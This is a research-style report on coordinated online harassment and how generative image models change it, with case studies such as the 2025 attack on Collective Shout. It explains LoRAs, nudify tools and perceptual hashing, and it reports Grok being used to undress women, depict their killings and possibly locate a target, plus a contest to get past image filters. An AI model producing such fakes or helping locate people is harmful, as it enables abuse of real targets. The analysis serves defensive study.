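# Coordinated harassment campaigns and the role of image-and-text generative models

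## Coordinated harassment and the models that make images

A coordinated harassment campaign is sustained abuse of one target by many accounts acting on a shared call, plan or cue. Many people may take part, or one person may run all the accounts. The abuse can consist of insults, threats, publishing private information, false complaints or pictures. Such campaigns are much older than image generators. Gamergate, the best-known early example, began in 2014 as a wave of threats against women in the video game industry.

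Since about 2023, harassers have also been able to use multimodal generative models, AI models that take text and images as input and produce images, video or text. They can turn a single photograph of the target and a sentence of instructions into a realistic picture of something that never happened. How much this worsens campaigns, if at all, depends on which parts of a campaign used to be difficult.

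### What harassers do

Brigading, or a raid, is an attack in which members of one online community go together to another place and flood a target with abuse. The word "brigading" comes from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. The Tony Blair Institute's *Social Media Futures* (2021) explains that members of one forum would privately agree to vote down comments in another, which hid those comments from other users. People now also use the word for mass replies, hostile quotations of a post and email campaigns. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists a related tactic, mass reporting, in which a group files false complaints to get the target's account or posts taken down.

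Dogpiling looks much the same to the person receiving it, but the participants need not share a home community, and many may not know they are part of a pile-on. *The View from the Other Side* (2017), an interview study of the Reddit forum Kotaku in Action, notes that the messages often go through private channels, so a sender cannot see that the target is getting hundreds of similar ones. Each message may be fairly mild, but the target still feels threatened.

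Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can use them. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) uses three categories from the ethicist David Douglas: tying a pseudonym to a real person, revealing where someone lives or how to reach them, and exposing intimate facts that damage a reputation. Most of this requires only text. *SoK*, a review by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues of more than 150 research papers and news articles, cites a study of over 4,500 doxxing attacks, of which 90% exposed a postal address and 60% a phone number.

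Hostile memes are pictures, usually with a few words on them, that mock or threaten a target in a form others will want to copy. According to PEN America's glossary for writers and journalists, *Defining Online Harassment*, harassers swamped two feminist hashtags with misogynistic messages and memes in 2015. Impersonation means posing as the target to hurt them. Thomas and colleagues mention a former partner who set up dating profiles in the target's name so strangers would turn up at the target's home and workplace.

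Image-based abuse mostly concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person that someone made or shared without consent. Synthetic NCII is made or altered with AI, often with a nudify tool, which is a site, app or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Thomas and colleagues put real and synthetic images in different classes because an attacker needs privileged access, such as a hacked account or a former partner's trust, to leak a real intimate picture, but needs only an ordinary photograph to fake one.

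These forms overlap. Posting a fake nude also becomes doxxing when the post includes the target's full name and employer.

### Why coordination is hard to prove

Calling abuse coordinated is a claim about why people acted, but outsiders mostly see only what they posted. *You Know What to Do* (Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical raid. A user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posts a link to a YouTube video, perhaps with the words "you know what to do", and hateful comments soon pour in under the video. Because nobody gives orders or assigns tasks, both this paper and *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) call such raids "semi-coordinated". The cue can be even less explicit. In 2016 white supremacists on Twitter began putting triple parentheses around the names of Jewish people, which PEN America describes as a way to set off a campaign without asking for one.

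Researchers therefore infer coordination from timing. The raid data that Mariconti and colleagues used rest on how fast hateful comments arrived under a video and how closely their timing matched that of posts in the 4chan thread that linked to it. The closer the match, the more often the same accounts commented on several videos, which suggests repeat raiders rather than viewers who happened to be angry. This is good evidence about a set of videos but weaker evidence about any one commenter. The method also depends on a public thread, so if raiders organise in a private chat, researchers have no posts to compare the comments with.

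The field also lacks null models, which are statistical baselines for how similarly unconnected users would behave anyway. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) identified this gap in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a review of 125 papers. Without such a baseline, a burst of similar posts could come from a single controller, a loose group with a common aim, or strangers reacting to the same news. The review treats all three as types of coordinated behaviour and notes that observers usually do not know the participants' intent.

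Platforms also struggle to identify coordinated harassment, despite having far more data. In *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), slides for a policy meeting in June, Facebook staff conceded that they had no "broadly accepted method of detecting or measuring brigading". They proposed a scale that runs from organic activity with no sign of coordination, through "directed" coordination, where someone issues a call to action, to "mobilized" coordination by extensive, covert or adversarial networks. That October, in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021), the company announced that it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, even where no single post broke a rule. It said it would need extra information or context to enforce this. Any count of coordinated campaigns therefore includes only those whose organisers left traces,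 and the true number is probably higher.

### A campaign in five steps

Investigators often cut an operation into stages and ask where they could stop it. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, drew on the work of Meta's threat intelligence teams to build a chain of ten links for hacking, scams, harassment and other abuse. It starts with acquiring assets such as email addresses and accounts, and one of its late links is keeping the operation alive. Breaking one link disrupts at least part of an operation, and not every operation uses every link. For harassment with pictures, five coarser steps are enough:

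1. Choosing a target. Someone singles out a person, often over a post or a news story, and points others towards them.
2. Gathering material. Harassers collect photographs, old posts, addresses and the names of relatives.
3. Making content. They write the messages and produce the memes, fake screenshots and altered pictures.
4. Spreading it. Accounts, real or fake, put the content in front of the target, the target's family or employer, or the public.
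5. Keeping it going. Participants report back, bring in newcomers and post again whatever a platform removes.

Much of what attackers do in a coordinated campaign is for each other's benefit. *Understanding the Phases and Themes of Coordinated Online Aggression*, a summary of ten years of research on attacks from 4chan and similar communities, describes attackers who start threads to draw others in, report back on the attack and congratulate one another afterwards.

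Image models most directly affect how a campaign makes content. They have a smaller use in spreading it, since they can supply profile pictures for fake accounts. A worked example by Nimmo and Hutchins involves fake accounts with computer-generated profile pictures. Image models could also help to keep a campaign going, if new pictures give participants a reason to come back. They do not supply willing participants, so they may change little for a campaign that was short of people but a lot for one that had an angry crowd and nobody who could make a convincing fake.

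### How the models work

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large set of captioned pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains. A neural network receives each noisy picture with its caption and predicts the noise, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure static and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise it predicts, typically a few dozen times, until a clean picture is left. The text request guides each round because the network has learned which pictures go with which words.

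Editing a photo by text request uses the same process, with the photo as an extra input. In one common method, the user marks a region, and the model fills only that region with noise and rebuilds it to fit both the request and the untouched surroundings. Other models take the whole photo and an instruction and determine which parts to change. When a nudify tool replaces only the clothing, the face and the room in the result are real. A general detector of AI images can miss a picture that is mostly authentic, so Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) had to train a separate detector for such edits in their study of sexual image requests on 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone*.

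Image-to-video models animate a single photograph. They hold the photo fixed as a starting point and remove noise from all the frames together, so the face and background stay consistent as the figure moves. This takes more computing power than generating an image. Cui and colleagues report that the image model SDXL needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have, while the video model Wan2.1 needs 24, more than many users have. Renting a video model online avoids the memory requirement, but in the one model family that Cui and colleagues priced, a clip cost about 17 times as much as an image.

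Vision-language models work in the opposite direction, from pictures to text. They cut an image into small patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers of the same kind they use for words, and produce an answer word by word. People ordinarily use them for tasks such as describing a photo or reading a sign in it. A harasser could use one to gather material, by guessing where a target took a picture, or to write a caption that mocks something in the background.

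A general model has seen many pictures of film stars and few or none of a given private person. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) fills that gap. It is a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a style or to one person's likeness. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and a LoRA leaves each grid W as it is and adds a correction that is the product of two thin grids, B and A:

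W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the correction needs only 16,000. That makes a LoRA quick to train and easy to share. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 20 photographs were enough to capture a specific person. An editing model can make a single fake from just one photo, but a LoRA is more useful for putting the same recognisable face in many different scenes.

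### Who can refuse, and who can ban

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, which handle every request. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, filter prompts and the images the model generates, keep records and close accounts. A refusal is any case in which the model declines a request or a filter blocks it. Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, is a hosted model, so its developer can take all of these measures, though it may choose not to.

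An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's oversight. The developer may publish it with a filter and a licence that forbids abuse, but a user can delete the filter and ignore the licence, and there is no account to ban. A LoRA, a small add-on file that modifies a model, can also restore abilities the developer left out. Sites that host these files can restrict new downloads, but not the use of copies people already have. Cui and colleagues found that the sexual add-on files circulating on 4chan are hard to remove permanently from the internet.

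Many harassers use nudify sites instead of installing software themselves. The site's operator has done the technical work, so the user only has to upload a photo and click a button. The operator could refuse requests, just as a large AI company could, but making these images is its business. A refusal by one model may therefore stop an image from being made, or it may only send the user elsewhere. This second outcome is called displacement, which means that abuse moves to another tool or site after someone blocks the first.

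### Recognising a picture that has already spread

Distribution-level defences target the spread of content rather than its creation. They include removing posts, banning accounts and delisting pages from search results. Many depend on recognising a known picture when somebody posts it again. Exact file comparison fails at this because saving a picture at a slightly different size changes the file. A perceptual hash avoids this problem because it is a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the image.

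One simple way to fingerprint a picture is to shrink it to a 4-by-4 grid of grey squares and calculate their average brightness. Each square lighter than the average becomes a 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a 16-bit fingerprint. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions where their fingerprints differ.

| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
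| Original | 1100 1110 0110 0011 | 0 |
| Smaller copy of the original | 1100 1110 0100 0011 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 0101 0011 1010 1010 | 9 |

The smaller copy differs from the original only at the eleventh bit. If the program treats a difference of two bits or fewer as a match, it catches the copy and lets the unrelated picture through. Working systems use longer fingerprints, often 64 or 256 bits, because with 16 bits too many unrelated pictures would match. Platforms can also share fingerprints through common schemes without passing on the pictures.

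Hash matching recognises only pictures that are already on a list. If a harasser uses an image generator to make the same scene again, the new picture can have a quite different hash, and the program will then treat it as unknown. This makes a single fake that thousands of people repost much easier to detect than thousands of separate fakes posted once each.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is what a model lets harassers do beyond what they could do with the tools they already had, which included photo editors, face-swap software and stolen pictures. Before the current models existed, Thomas and colleagues listed "photoshopping" and deepfakes among the established means of attack. In their survey of 22 countries between 2016 and 2018, 5% of people said someone had posted private photos of them to embarrass them. PEN America records that a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist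 Rana Ayyub was shared more than 40,000 times. A count of AI-generated images in a campaign therefore shows that harassers used a model, but showing uplift would also require evidence that the same people probably could not, or would not, have done similar damage with the older tools.

The most plausible gain is that making fakes takes less skill. According to Cui and colleagues, face-swap programs such as DeepFaceLab required technical expertise, so few people could produce this material. If lack of skill was the main obstacle, many of the people making fakes now should be people who could not have made them before. Private people would then also become practical targets, because a model can work from one photo, while older methods worked best on celebrities with hours of footage. Comparing targets before and after this change needs care, because the largest older site for sexual deepfakes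 allowed only celebrities, and its records cannot show how often its users would have picked a classmate or a colleague.

Speed should matter most when a campaign is driven by a news story and the crowd will lose interest within days. The importance of volume is less clear. A thousand reposts of one picture can already overwhelm a person, so a larger number of different pictures has to add something that reposts don't, such as getting past perceptual hashes or holding the crowd's attention. Realism matters a great deal when the harm depends on people believing the picture, as with a faked picture of a politician taking a bribe. It perhaps matters much less when the aim is to humiliate, since an obvious fake can also do that.

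Harassers can also tailor content to one person, using the target's own street, their child, or something they posted yesterday. A patient harasser with a photo editor could always do this for one victim in an evening, but with a model they might do it for fifty in the same time.

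## Campaigns measured before image generators were common

Gamergate's participants did most of their harm with words. In August 2014 a former partner of the game developer Zoë Quinn published a long post about their relationship. Many readers took it as proof that Quinn had traded sex for favourable reviews, although the journalist they accused had never reviewed Quinn's game. Users of 4chan, and later of a less moderated imitation called 8chan, planned attacks in threads and chat rooms, while a Twitter hashtag drew in many other people. Harassers published home addresses, sent threats of rape and murder, and pressed advertisers to drop websites that criticised the campaign. Quinn, the developer Brianna Wu and the media critic Anita Sarkeesian each temporarily left home out of fear. That October Sarkeesian cancelled a lecture at Utah State University after someone emailed the university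 threatening a mass shooting. Many participants said they only wanted honest games journalism, and some probably did, so it is still hard to say how many people belonged to the campaign.

One famous case is a poor guide to ordinary campaigns. Around 2016, computer scientists began counting attacks in bulk, and their figures are the baseline for any claim about how much generative models help attackers. The figures can show which parts of a campaign were already easy before people could generate images from text.

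### How a raid runs

A raid from 4chan usually goes through five phases: a call, preparation, the attack, reporting back and celebration. The call is a new thread with a link to the target and a short message. *A First Look at Zoombombing* (Ling, Balcı and colleagues, 2020) quotes a typical one: "My English class, come in and trolley for a while." Zoombombing means joining an online meeting to disrupt it, and it grew rapidly when schools moved online in March 2020. Some callers give no instructions, because a link and a photograph of the target are enough.

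During preparation, people add details to the thread, such as a meeting password, the target's other accounts or private information. The form of the attack then depends on what the site allows. In online classes, raiders have shouted slurs, used screen sharing to show pornography, and taken the names of real students so that the teacher could not tell whom to remove. Afterwards, some post screenshots in the thread as proof. Some people who call for an attack mention no grievance, only that they are bored.

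This habit of reporting back makes raids measurable. In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) collected 8.3 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, over two and a half months of 2016. They examined the timing of comments under 19,568 YouTube videos linked in /pol/ threads, since they could not rely on finding explicit calls to attack, which can get users banned from 4chan.

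The study measures the lag between posts in the 4chan thread and comments under the YouTube video. It pairs every post with every comment, subtracts the post's time from the comment's, and finds the most common difference. Suppose people post in the thread at minutes 2, 5 and 9 and comment under the video at minutes 3, 6 and 10. The nine differences are 1, 4, 8, −2, 1, 5, −6, −3 and 1. Only 1 repeats, so the lag is one minute. The method also smooths the differences, because real delays vary a little, and measures time as a fraction of the thread's life. People who comment on YouTube and immediately boast about it on 4chan produce a lag near zero, and videos with such lags also received more comments containing slurs.

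For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while people were still discussing the link on /pol/. The researchers looked at a period twenty times as long as the thread's life, so about 5% of peaks would fall within the thread's life by chance. Raids may not explain all of the excess, because a new video attracts links and comments at the same time. Hine and colleagues present evidence that raids happen, but do not claim to identify which videos were raided.

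### Choosing a target

Mariconti and colleagues asked whether a program could identify future targets as soon as the videos were uploaded. From the /pol/ data, they kept 428 videos that met strict thresholds for a raid. For comparison, they used 789 videos that /pol/ users had linked but not raided, and 14,444 other YouTube videos. They trained three classifiers, one on the title, tags and other metadata, one on an automatic transcript, and one on the thumbnail.

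The details alone distinguished raided videos from all the rest with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen raided video above a randomly chosen unraided one, so guessing would give 0.5. The thumbnails gave only 0.61. The top words in the transcripts of raided videos included "black", "police", "white", "shot" and "gun". Raiders went after the subjects they argued about every day and needed no research to find a target.

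Despite the score of 0.94, most early warnings would be false because raids are rare. The test set held 85 raided videos and 14,890 others. One of the two best combined systems caught 82% of the raided videos, but only 4% of the videos it flagged had been raided (a precision of 0.04). A moderator would have to check between 1,500 and 2,000 videos to find about 70 raids, and the share of raided videos on YouTube as a whole is surely far lower than in this test. Precision rose to 0.35 when the program sorted only videos that /pol/ users had already linked. Watching /pol/ threads therefore looks more practical than screening every upload.

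Calls for Zoombombing usually came from someone in the targeted meeting. Ling and colleagues examined posts with meeting links from the first seven months of 2020 and found 123 threads on 4chan and 95 English-language tweets that called for an attack. Most targeted lectures. They attributed 70% of the calls on 4chan and 82% of those on Twitter to insiders, typically students in the class. Nearly all the calls were for attacks on meetings already under way. Passwords gave little protection, because 64 of the 95 tweets included one. Outsiders relied on insiders for access, and better images would not have helped them get in.

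*Hate Raids on Twitch* includes interviews with seven streamers who are Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and they largely described the 2021 raids on Twitch, a live video site, as attacks on their identity. The paper's larger dataset also contains raids in which the identity-based abuse did not match the streamer's identity. This suggests that some raiders used the same slurs on whoever was live.

### Getting people to join

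Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, studied attacks between 36,000 Reddit communities using 1.8 billion comments from January 2014 to April 2017. They found posts in one community that linked to a post in another, then checked whether members of the first community appeared in the second. Some would have appeared there without the link, so the researchers compared each linked post with an unlinked one from the same community and about the same time. Research on coordination mostly lacks such a baseline. Over 12 hours, comments by members of the linking community grew 1.6-fold on the unlinked posts and 8.8-fold on the linked ones.

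The researchers counted any growth in comments above 1.6-fold as a mobilisation. This is a low threshold, since an increase from one comment before the link to two after it would qualify. Even so, only 22,075 of 137,113 links met it, about one in six. In 1,809 of those cases, the post containing the link was hostile to the community it linked to. The 1,809 figure is rough, because a program classified the posts by tone and its labels matched those of human readers 80% of the time.

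Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the hostile mobilisations. People whose calls to mobilise succeeded were more active in their community than those whose calls failed. The people who answered were less active than comparable members and had used more angry words in the previous month. A call took one post to make, but it worked better when its author was an established member of a community already prone to conflict.

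*Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) defines conflict by where users behave badly, judged by each community's own norms, rather than by who posted a link. On that measure, 77.2% of conflicts ran in both directions, though often with unequal force, and most were minor. This is less lopsided than the link-based result, but the two are compatible if low-level hostility is widespread and mutual while a few communities do most of the organised attacking.

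Calls often failed on 4chan too. Of the 123 Zoombombing threads, 46 drew no reply, and in another 20 users refused to take part, sometimes with the stock answer that they were "not your personal army". Half of the threads were active for less than five minutes, compared with 30 minutes for threads that Ling and colleagues sampled at random.

Hine and colleagues tracked "Operation Google", a plan proposed in a /pol/ thread in September 2016. Users would replace racial slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Skype" to spoil the data for new anti-abuse software that Google and Twitter were introducing. On /pol/, use of the word "Google" rose to more than five times its normal rate on the first day, but the burst had ended four days later. Although press coverage had made the campaign look far larger, its most popular hashtag on Twitter appeared in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on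 its busiest day.

None of these studies tested whether fresh pictures would have brought more people in or kept them there longer.

### Volume, and who receives it

Raids on Twitch began as a friendly practice in which a streamer who was about to finish sent the audience to another channel. In a hate raid, accounts flood the target's live chat with abuse, and many of them are bots (accounts run by a program). A second paper also titled *Hate Raids on Twitch* treats these raids as joint attacks by people and bots, and argues that the same pattern could move to any new platform with many interactive features and little moderation. Well-known streamers could moderate their chat strictly, but smaller ones could not do so without losing the conversation with viewers that they depended on.

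The seven streamers interviewed about 2021 said that year's attacks stood out for their persistence and scale. One recalled that earlier attacks came as a single burst and would then "die out for a while". Experiences varied widely, and another streamer had been through only one hate raid. Seven accounts are too few to establish how common any of this was, but they show that harassers could already keep up a flood of text without a large crowd. An image generator could change what the messages contain but cannot add much to their number.

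A small crowd can also hurt someone if it concentrates on a few people. Kumar and colleagues mapped who replied to whom in the invaded Reddit threads and scored how easily a chain of replies starting with an attacker would lead to each defender. The score was zero for 83% of defenders and at least ten times the average for about 1%. Moderators removed comments in these threads at 25 times the usual rate. Over the following month, defenders posted less in their own community, while attackers posted more there.

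Defenders who answered back angrily were more likely to stay active afterwards. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fighting back may work better than ignoring attackers. But the data would look much the same if the people who answer back were already the least likely to leave.

### Where the pictures came from

Long before image generators were common, Hine and colleagues counted 2.2 million image posts on /pol/, containing about a million different files. Around 70% of those files appeared only once, and nearly 95% appeared no more than five times. The true amount of copying was higher, because they compared exact files and so counted a resized copy as a new picture.

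Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, dealt with resized copies by using perceptual hashes as fingerprints. They gathered 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute a 64-bit fingerprint for every image.
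2. Group the images from /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Two images count as neighbours if their fingerprints differ in at most 8 bits, and a group needs a core of at least five close images.
3. Take the most central image of each group and compare it with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of memes that volunteers write. This put a name to about 12,600 of the 63,900 groups. When three of the researchers checked 200 of the named groups by hand, 89% were right.
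4. Search all of Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab in the dataset for images that match the central image of a named group.
5. Use the times of the matching posts to estimate which community passed a meme to which.

The last step relies on a Hawkes process, a statistical model for events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In simplified form, the rate at which community k posts a given meme at time t is

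λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σᵢ w(cᵢ→k) · g(t − tᵢ)

The first term, μₖ, is the background rate at which posts would appear in community k without any influence from the communities in the model. The sum runs over all earlier posts of the meme, where post i appeared in community cᵢ at time tᵢ. The weight w(cᵢ→k) is the expected number of extra posts in k caused by one post in cᵢ, and g describes how that effect fades. If the weight from Twitter to Reddit is 1.2, each post on Twitter leads on average to 1.2 more on Reddit.

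Once a program has fitted these numbers, the researchers can divide up the credit for any single post. Suppose someone posts the meme on Reddit when the background rate there contributes 0.2 to the total rate, an earlier post on /pol/ contributes 0.6 and an earlier post on Twitter contributes 0.2. Then /pol/ directly gets 60% of the credit. If /pol/ already had half the credit for the Twitter post, it gets another 10%, for 70% in all. The method can therefore follow a meme through a chain of posts.

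"Cause" here still means a pattern in timing. If a meme started in a Facebook group or a private chat, the model would count its first appearance on Reddit as background. The search also began with memes found in three fringe communities, so it misses memes that never appeared there.

Users of /pol/ posted far more meme images than users of The_Donald (1.57 million against 82,000), but their images spread less on average. For every 100 meme images posted on /pol/, the model attributed only about 4 posts in other communities to them, compared with 46 for The_Donald. Because of its volume, /pol/ still accounted for more posts elsewhere in total, over 60,000 against roughly 38,000. Zannettou and colleagues compare /pol/ to natural selection because it produces a huge number of variants and only the best spread to other communities.

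If that explanation is right, easier production could help a campaign by giving it more attempts. But The_Donald was far more successful per image at spreading memes, with a small fraction of the output, which suggests that the audience and the people who share the images matter. The study cannot separate the two explanations, and it did not test whether generated memes spread any better.

People also keep sharing old memes, since reposting a picture takes only a few seconds. On Twitter in 2016 and 2017, Anita Sarkeesian was the fifth most common person in the memes that the researchers traced, ahead of Bernie Sanders and Vladimir Putin. Memes of her appeared in 2,764 posts in a 1% sample of tweets. Some of those posts were probably friendly or neutral, but people were still circulating many pictures of one of Gamergate's main targets two years after it began.

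### What still took skill

Harassers in these studies mostly used pictures they could find rather than make. Zoombombers showed ordinary pornography. The most common memes on /pol/ were variants of a cartoon frog, followed closely by an antisemitic caricature. Many of the /pol/ images that fitted no group were photographs of random people from social media, which harassers could use in personal attacks. They still needed skill only to make a new, believable picture of a particular private person.

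Harassers may have relied heavily on stock pictures because they wanted fakes of the target and could not make them, or because a slur, a home address and an old meme were enough for their purposes. None of these studies recorded how long a picture took to make or what participants wanted to make but couldn't, so they provide a much firmer baseline for recruitment and volume than for image-making.

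The studies are also getting old. They describe platforms between 2014 and about 2023, and some of their data sources have since closed or become expensive. Zannettou et al. and Ling et al. both relied on Twitter's free 1% sample of tweets, which the company withdrew in 2023 when it began to charge for access. The same year, Reddit cut off Pushshift, the public archive that supplied the Reddit posts for the meme study. Researchers can still collect posts from 4chan, as Cui et al. did for their 2026 study, but that study covers requests for sexual images, not raids. There seems to be no count of raids on a similar scale from 2025 or 2026, so since image generators became common, raids could have grown larger or more frequent without anyone measuring the change.

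## Case reports of campaigns that used generated images

Most of the evidence on how recent campaigns use image generators comes from reports on single cases, some written by journalists and others by the targets or their allies. In six cases from 2024 to 2026, harassers used the models in quite different ways, and the evidence that harassers within each case acted together ranges from strong to almost none.

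| Target | Trigger | Evidence of coordination | What harassers generated | Steps it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Shout, 2025–26 | Removal of games from two online shops | 4chan post, staff list with a call to attack | Fake headlines, killings, sexual fakes | Making content, keeping it going |
| Taylor Swift, January 2024 | A contest to get past filters | 4chan thread, Telegram group | Sexual images | Making content, keeping it going |
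| Women in #DignifAI, February 2024 | Disapproval of revealing photos | 4chan threads, shared hashtag | Added clothes, removed tattoos | Choosing targets, making content |
| Renee Good, January 2026 | Her killing by a federal agent | Similar requests after the same news | Bikini image | Making and spreading content |
| Eileen Gu and Mikaela Shiffrin, 2026 | Fame from the Winter Olympics | None known | Sexual fakes | Making content |
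| Kylie Brewer, January 2026 | Unclear | An impersonation account | Nude images | Spreading content |

### How the attack on Collective Shout began

Collective Shout is a small Australian charity that has campaigned since 2009 against the sexualisation of women and girls. In April 2025 it began pressing for the removal of *No Mercy*, a game that simulated rape and incest, and of hundreds of similar games. Most were on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, or itch.io, a smaller one popular with independent developers. It then published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the letter came out on 11 July, Steam tightened its rules on 15 July, and itch.io delisted every adult game on 23 July.

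The backlash started within days. According to Place (2026), a journalist who interviewed the group's director, Melinda Tankard Reist, the attackers first tried to portray the women as enemies of free speech. They then turned to humiliation and physical threats.

Some harassers openly called on others to join in. *Gamer Gate Returns*, an August 2025 briefing from the Online Hate Prevention Institute, quotes a staff member who searched for her email address and found it on 4chan, with her name, her photo and an instruction to rape the women listed. A man on X named the whole staff and urged his readers to fight until the women were dead. On Reddit, people replied to false claims about the group by mentioning Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive, as a coded call for assassination.

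These posts are enough to call the attack coordinated, but they do not show how many people were answering a call and how many were simply angry about the games. One staff member's description of "hundreds of thousands of anonymous men" was an impression, not a count. In *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026), Caitlin Roper, the group's campaigns manager, says many threats came from accounts with real names and faces, which suggests the senders were more likely a crowd that felt justified than a covert network.

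In August 2026 the Online Hate Prevention Institute published a 129-page report on the case, *Technology Facilitated Violence Against Women*. As Delaney quotes it, the report rejects the idea of a "spontaneous backlash" and finds "a convergence of misogyny, misinformation, and coordinated intimidation". The institute was not a neutral observer, since it had worked with Collective Shout before and had helped the women respond to the threats. Its own notice, *Threats of rape, murder and deepfake porn used against women*, says it wrote the report "in conjunction with" the group. The institute had also read private messages that outsiders never saw, so it is a strong source on what the women received, but its conclusions about the attackers' motives and numbers need more caution.

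### Fake headlines, killings and sexual images

Harassers produced fake newspaper headlines saying that the women were in court for interfering with minors. Tankard Reist told Place that people believed the headlines and reposted them by the thousands, and that a year later X had still not removed claims that she was a paedophile. A fake headline contains no nudity or gore, so a filter that looks for either would let it through.

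Other pictures showed named women being killed. In *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising*, Hsu (2025) describes one of Roper hanging from a noose and another of her on fire and screaming. Others showed the women flayed, decapitated or fed into a wood chipper. Hsu, a New York Times reporter, wrote that AI had "seemingly enabled" some of this material. Her caution is reasonable because outsiders usually can't tell from a picture which program made it, but some of the harassers said they had used Grok.

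Several of the images showed Roper in a blue floral dress that she owns. She found this more disturbing than a generic threat, understandably, since it suggested that somebody had been watching her. According to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a fuller reprint of Hsu's article, Roper had worn the dress in a newspaper photo a few years earlier, which is probably where it came from. An editing model that starts from a photo tends to keep the clothes, so the harasser may have included the dress without intending to.

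About five weeks into the campaign, Roper wrote in Women's Agenda that someone had posted a pornographic picture with her face on it. Delaney also reports a deepfake video and says harassers used Grok to digitally undress her. Michael West Media's *Activists faced ‘hellish fury’ over violent game ban* (2026), a news agency report, adds that people used nudify apps on the women's photos.

Much of the campaign did not involve images. Harassers circulated home addresses and phone numbers, sent threats by email, attempted hacking and targeted the group's finances and donors. One man asked Grok where a staff member lived and where she liked to get coffee. Roper wrote that opponents used to spend hours on such research and that AI now did it for them. The published accounts include the man's questions but not Grok's answers, so it is uncertain how much Grok helped him.

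### What older tools could have done

Collective Shout had faced public disagreement for 16 years, so its staff can compare newer attacks with older ones, which few targets can do. Tankard Reist told Place that earlier opponents did not have tools that could produce false photographs and headlines within seconds. They would have had to mock them up, which took more work and looked less accurate.

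Roper's testimony is credible, but AI was not the only thing that had changed. The group's success in 2025 affected thousands of games, which probably angered far more people than its usual complaints about advertisers did. Roper also said X had almost no moderation and let people she had blocked read her posts. A larger crowd on a more permissive platform might have made this campaign worse than earlier ones even without image generators.

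AI also helped harassers more with some kinds of material than with others. It helped least with the fake headlines. Anyone with a photo editor could already put false words under a newspaper's name, and the headlines spread because thousands of people were willing to repost them. For the sexual images, face-swap software was already available. Roper described the first one she received as her face superimposed on pornography, which either face-swap software or a generative model could have produced.

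The case for uplift is stronger for the pictures of killings. Hsu describes a Florida judge who in 2023 received a video in which an avatar that looked and walked like her was hacked and shot to death. The video was probably made with the character editor in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5. A determined person could already stage the murder of a private individual this way, but had to build the character first, and the result looked like a game. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hsu that a single profile image is now enough for a realistic likeness. The five women from Collective Shout were not film stars, and the attackers had realistic pictures of several of them within weeks.

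The number of images is unclear. A caption in The Star refers to hundreds of violent AI images of Roper, but the article itself refers to hundreds of harassing posts sent to her, some of which may not have contained an image.

The abuse sometimes continued without new images. One man who had sent Roper death threats came back each time she blocked him, and by the time she wrote her essay she had blocked 22 of his accounts. He announced himself by sending the same image of a knife, or the same pornographic fake of her, with the words "Guess who!" He needed a model at most once. After that he relied on X letting him open new accounts, and stricter refusals by the model would not have stopped him from resending an image he already had.

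### Reporting the abuse one post at a time

X removed some of the images and accounts. It told Roper that it had "limited visibility" on some posts that threatened to rape and kill her, but in most cases it found no violation, including for the picture of her face on pornography. When X took down a post, it often left the account up, and the owner could post the same thing again. X once recommended that she follow one of her harassers.

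Roper eventually posted some examples of the abuse herself. X then told her that she had broken its rules on gratuitous gore and temporarily locked her account. She also disappeared from the site's search results, which she took as a punishment. X had treated similar pictures as acceptable when harassers sent them. Neither X nor its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, answered Hsu's questions, so it is unclear whether different staff, an automatic filter or a policy explains the inconsistency.

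Australia has a regulator for such cases, the eSafety Commissioner, who can order platforms to remove harmful material. Tankard Reist told Place that for every single post the group had to submit:

- a screenshot of the post
- the post's web address
- the web address of the user's profile
- proof that the group had reported the post to the platform
- the platform's answer

The women could not submit posts in bulk. They gave up after 55 complaints, which would have required 275 pieces of evidence under the rules. By then they had received thousands of threats. The last requirement also meant that they had to wait for X before they could complain about it. A procedure like this may work for someone with one persistent abuser, but when a thousand accounts repost one picture, it treats each repost as a separate problem.

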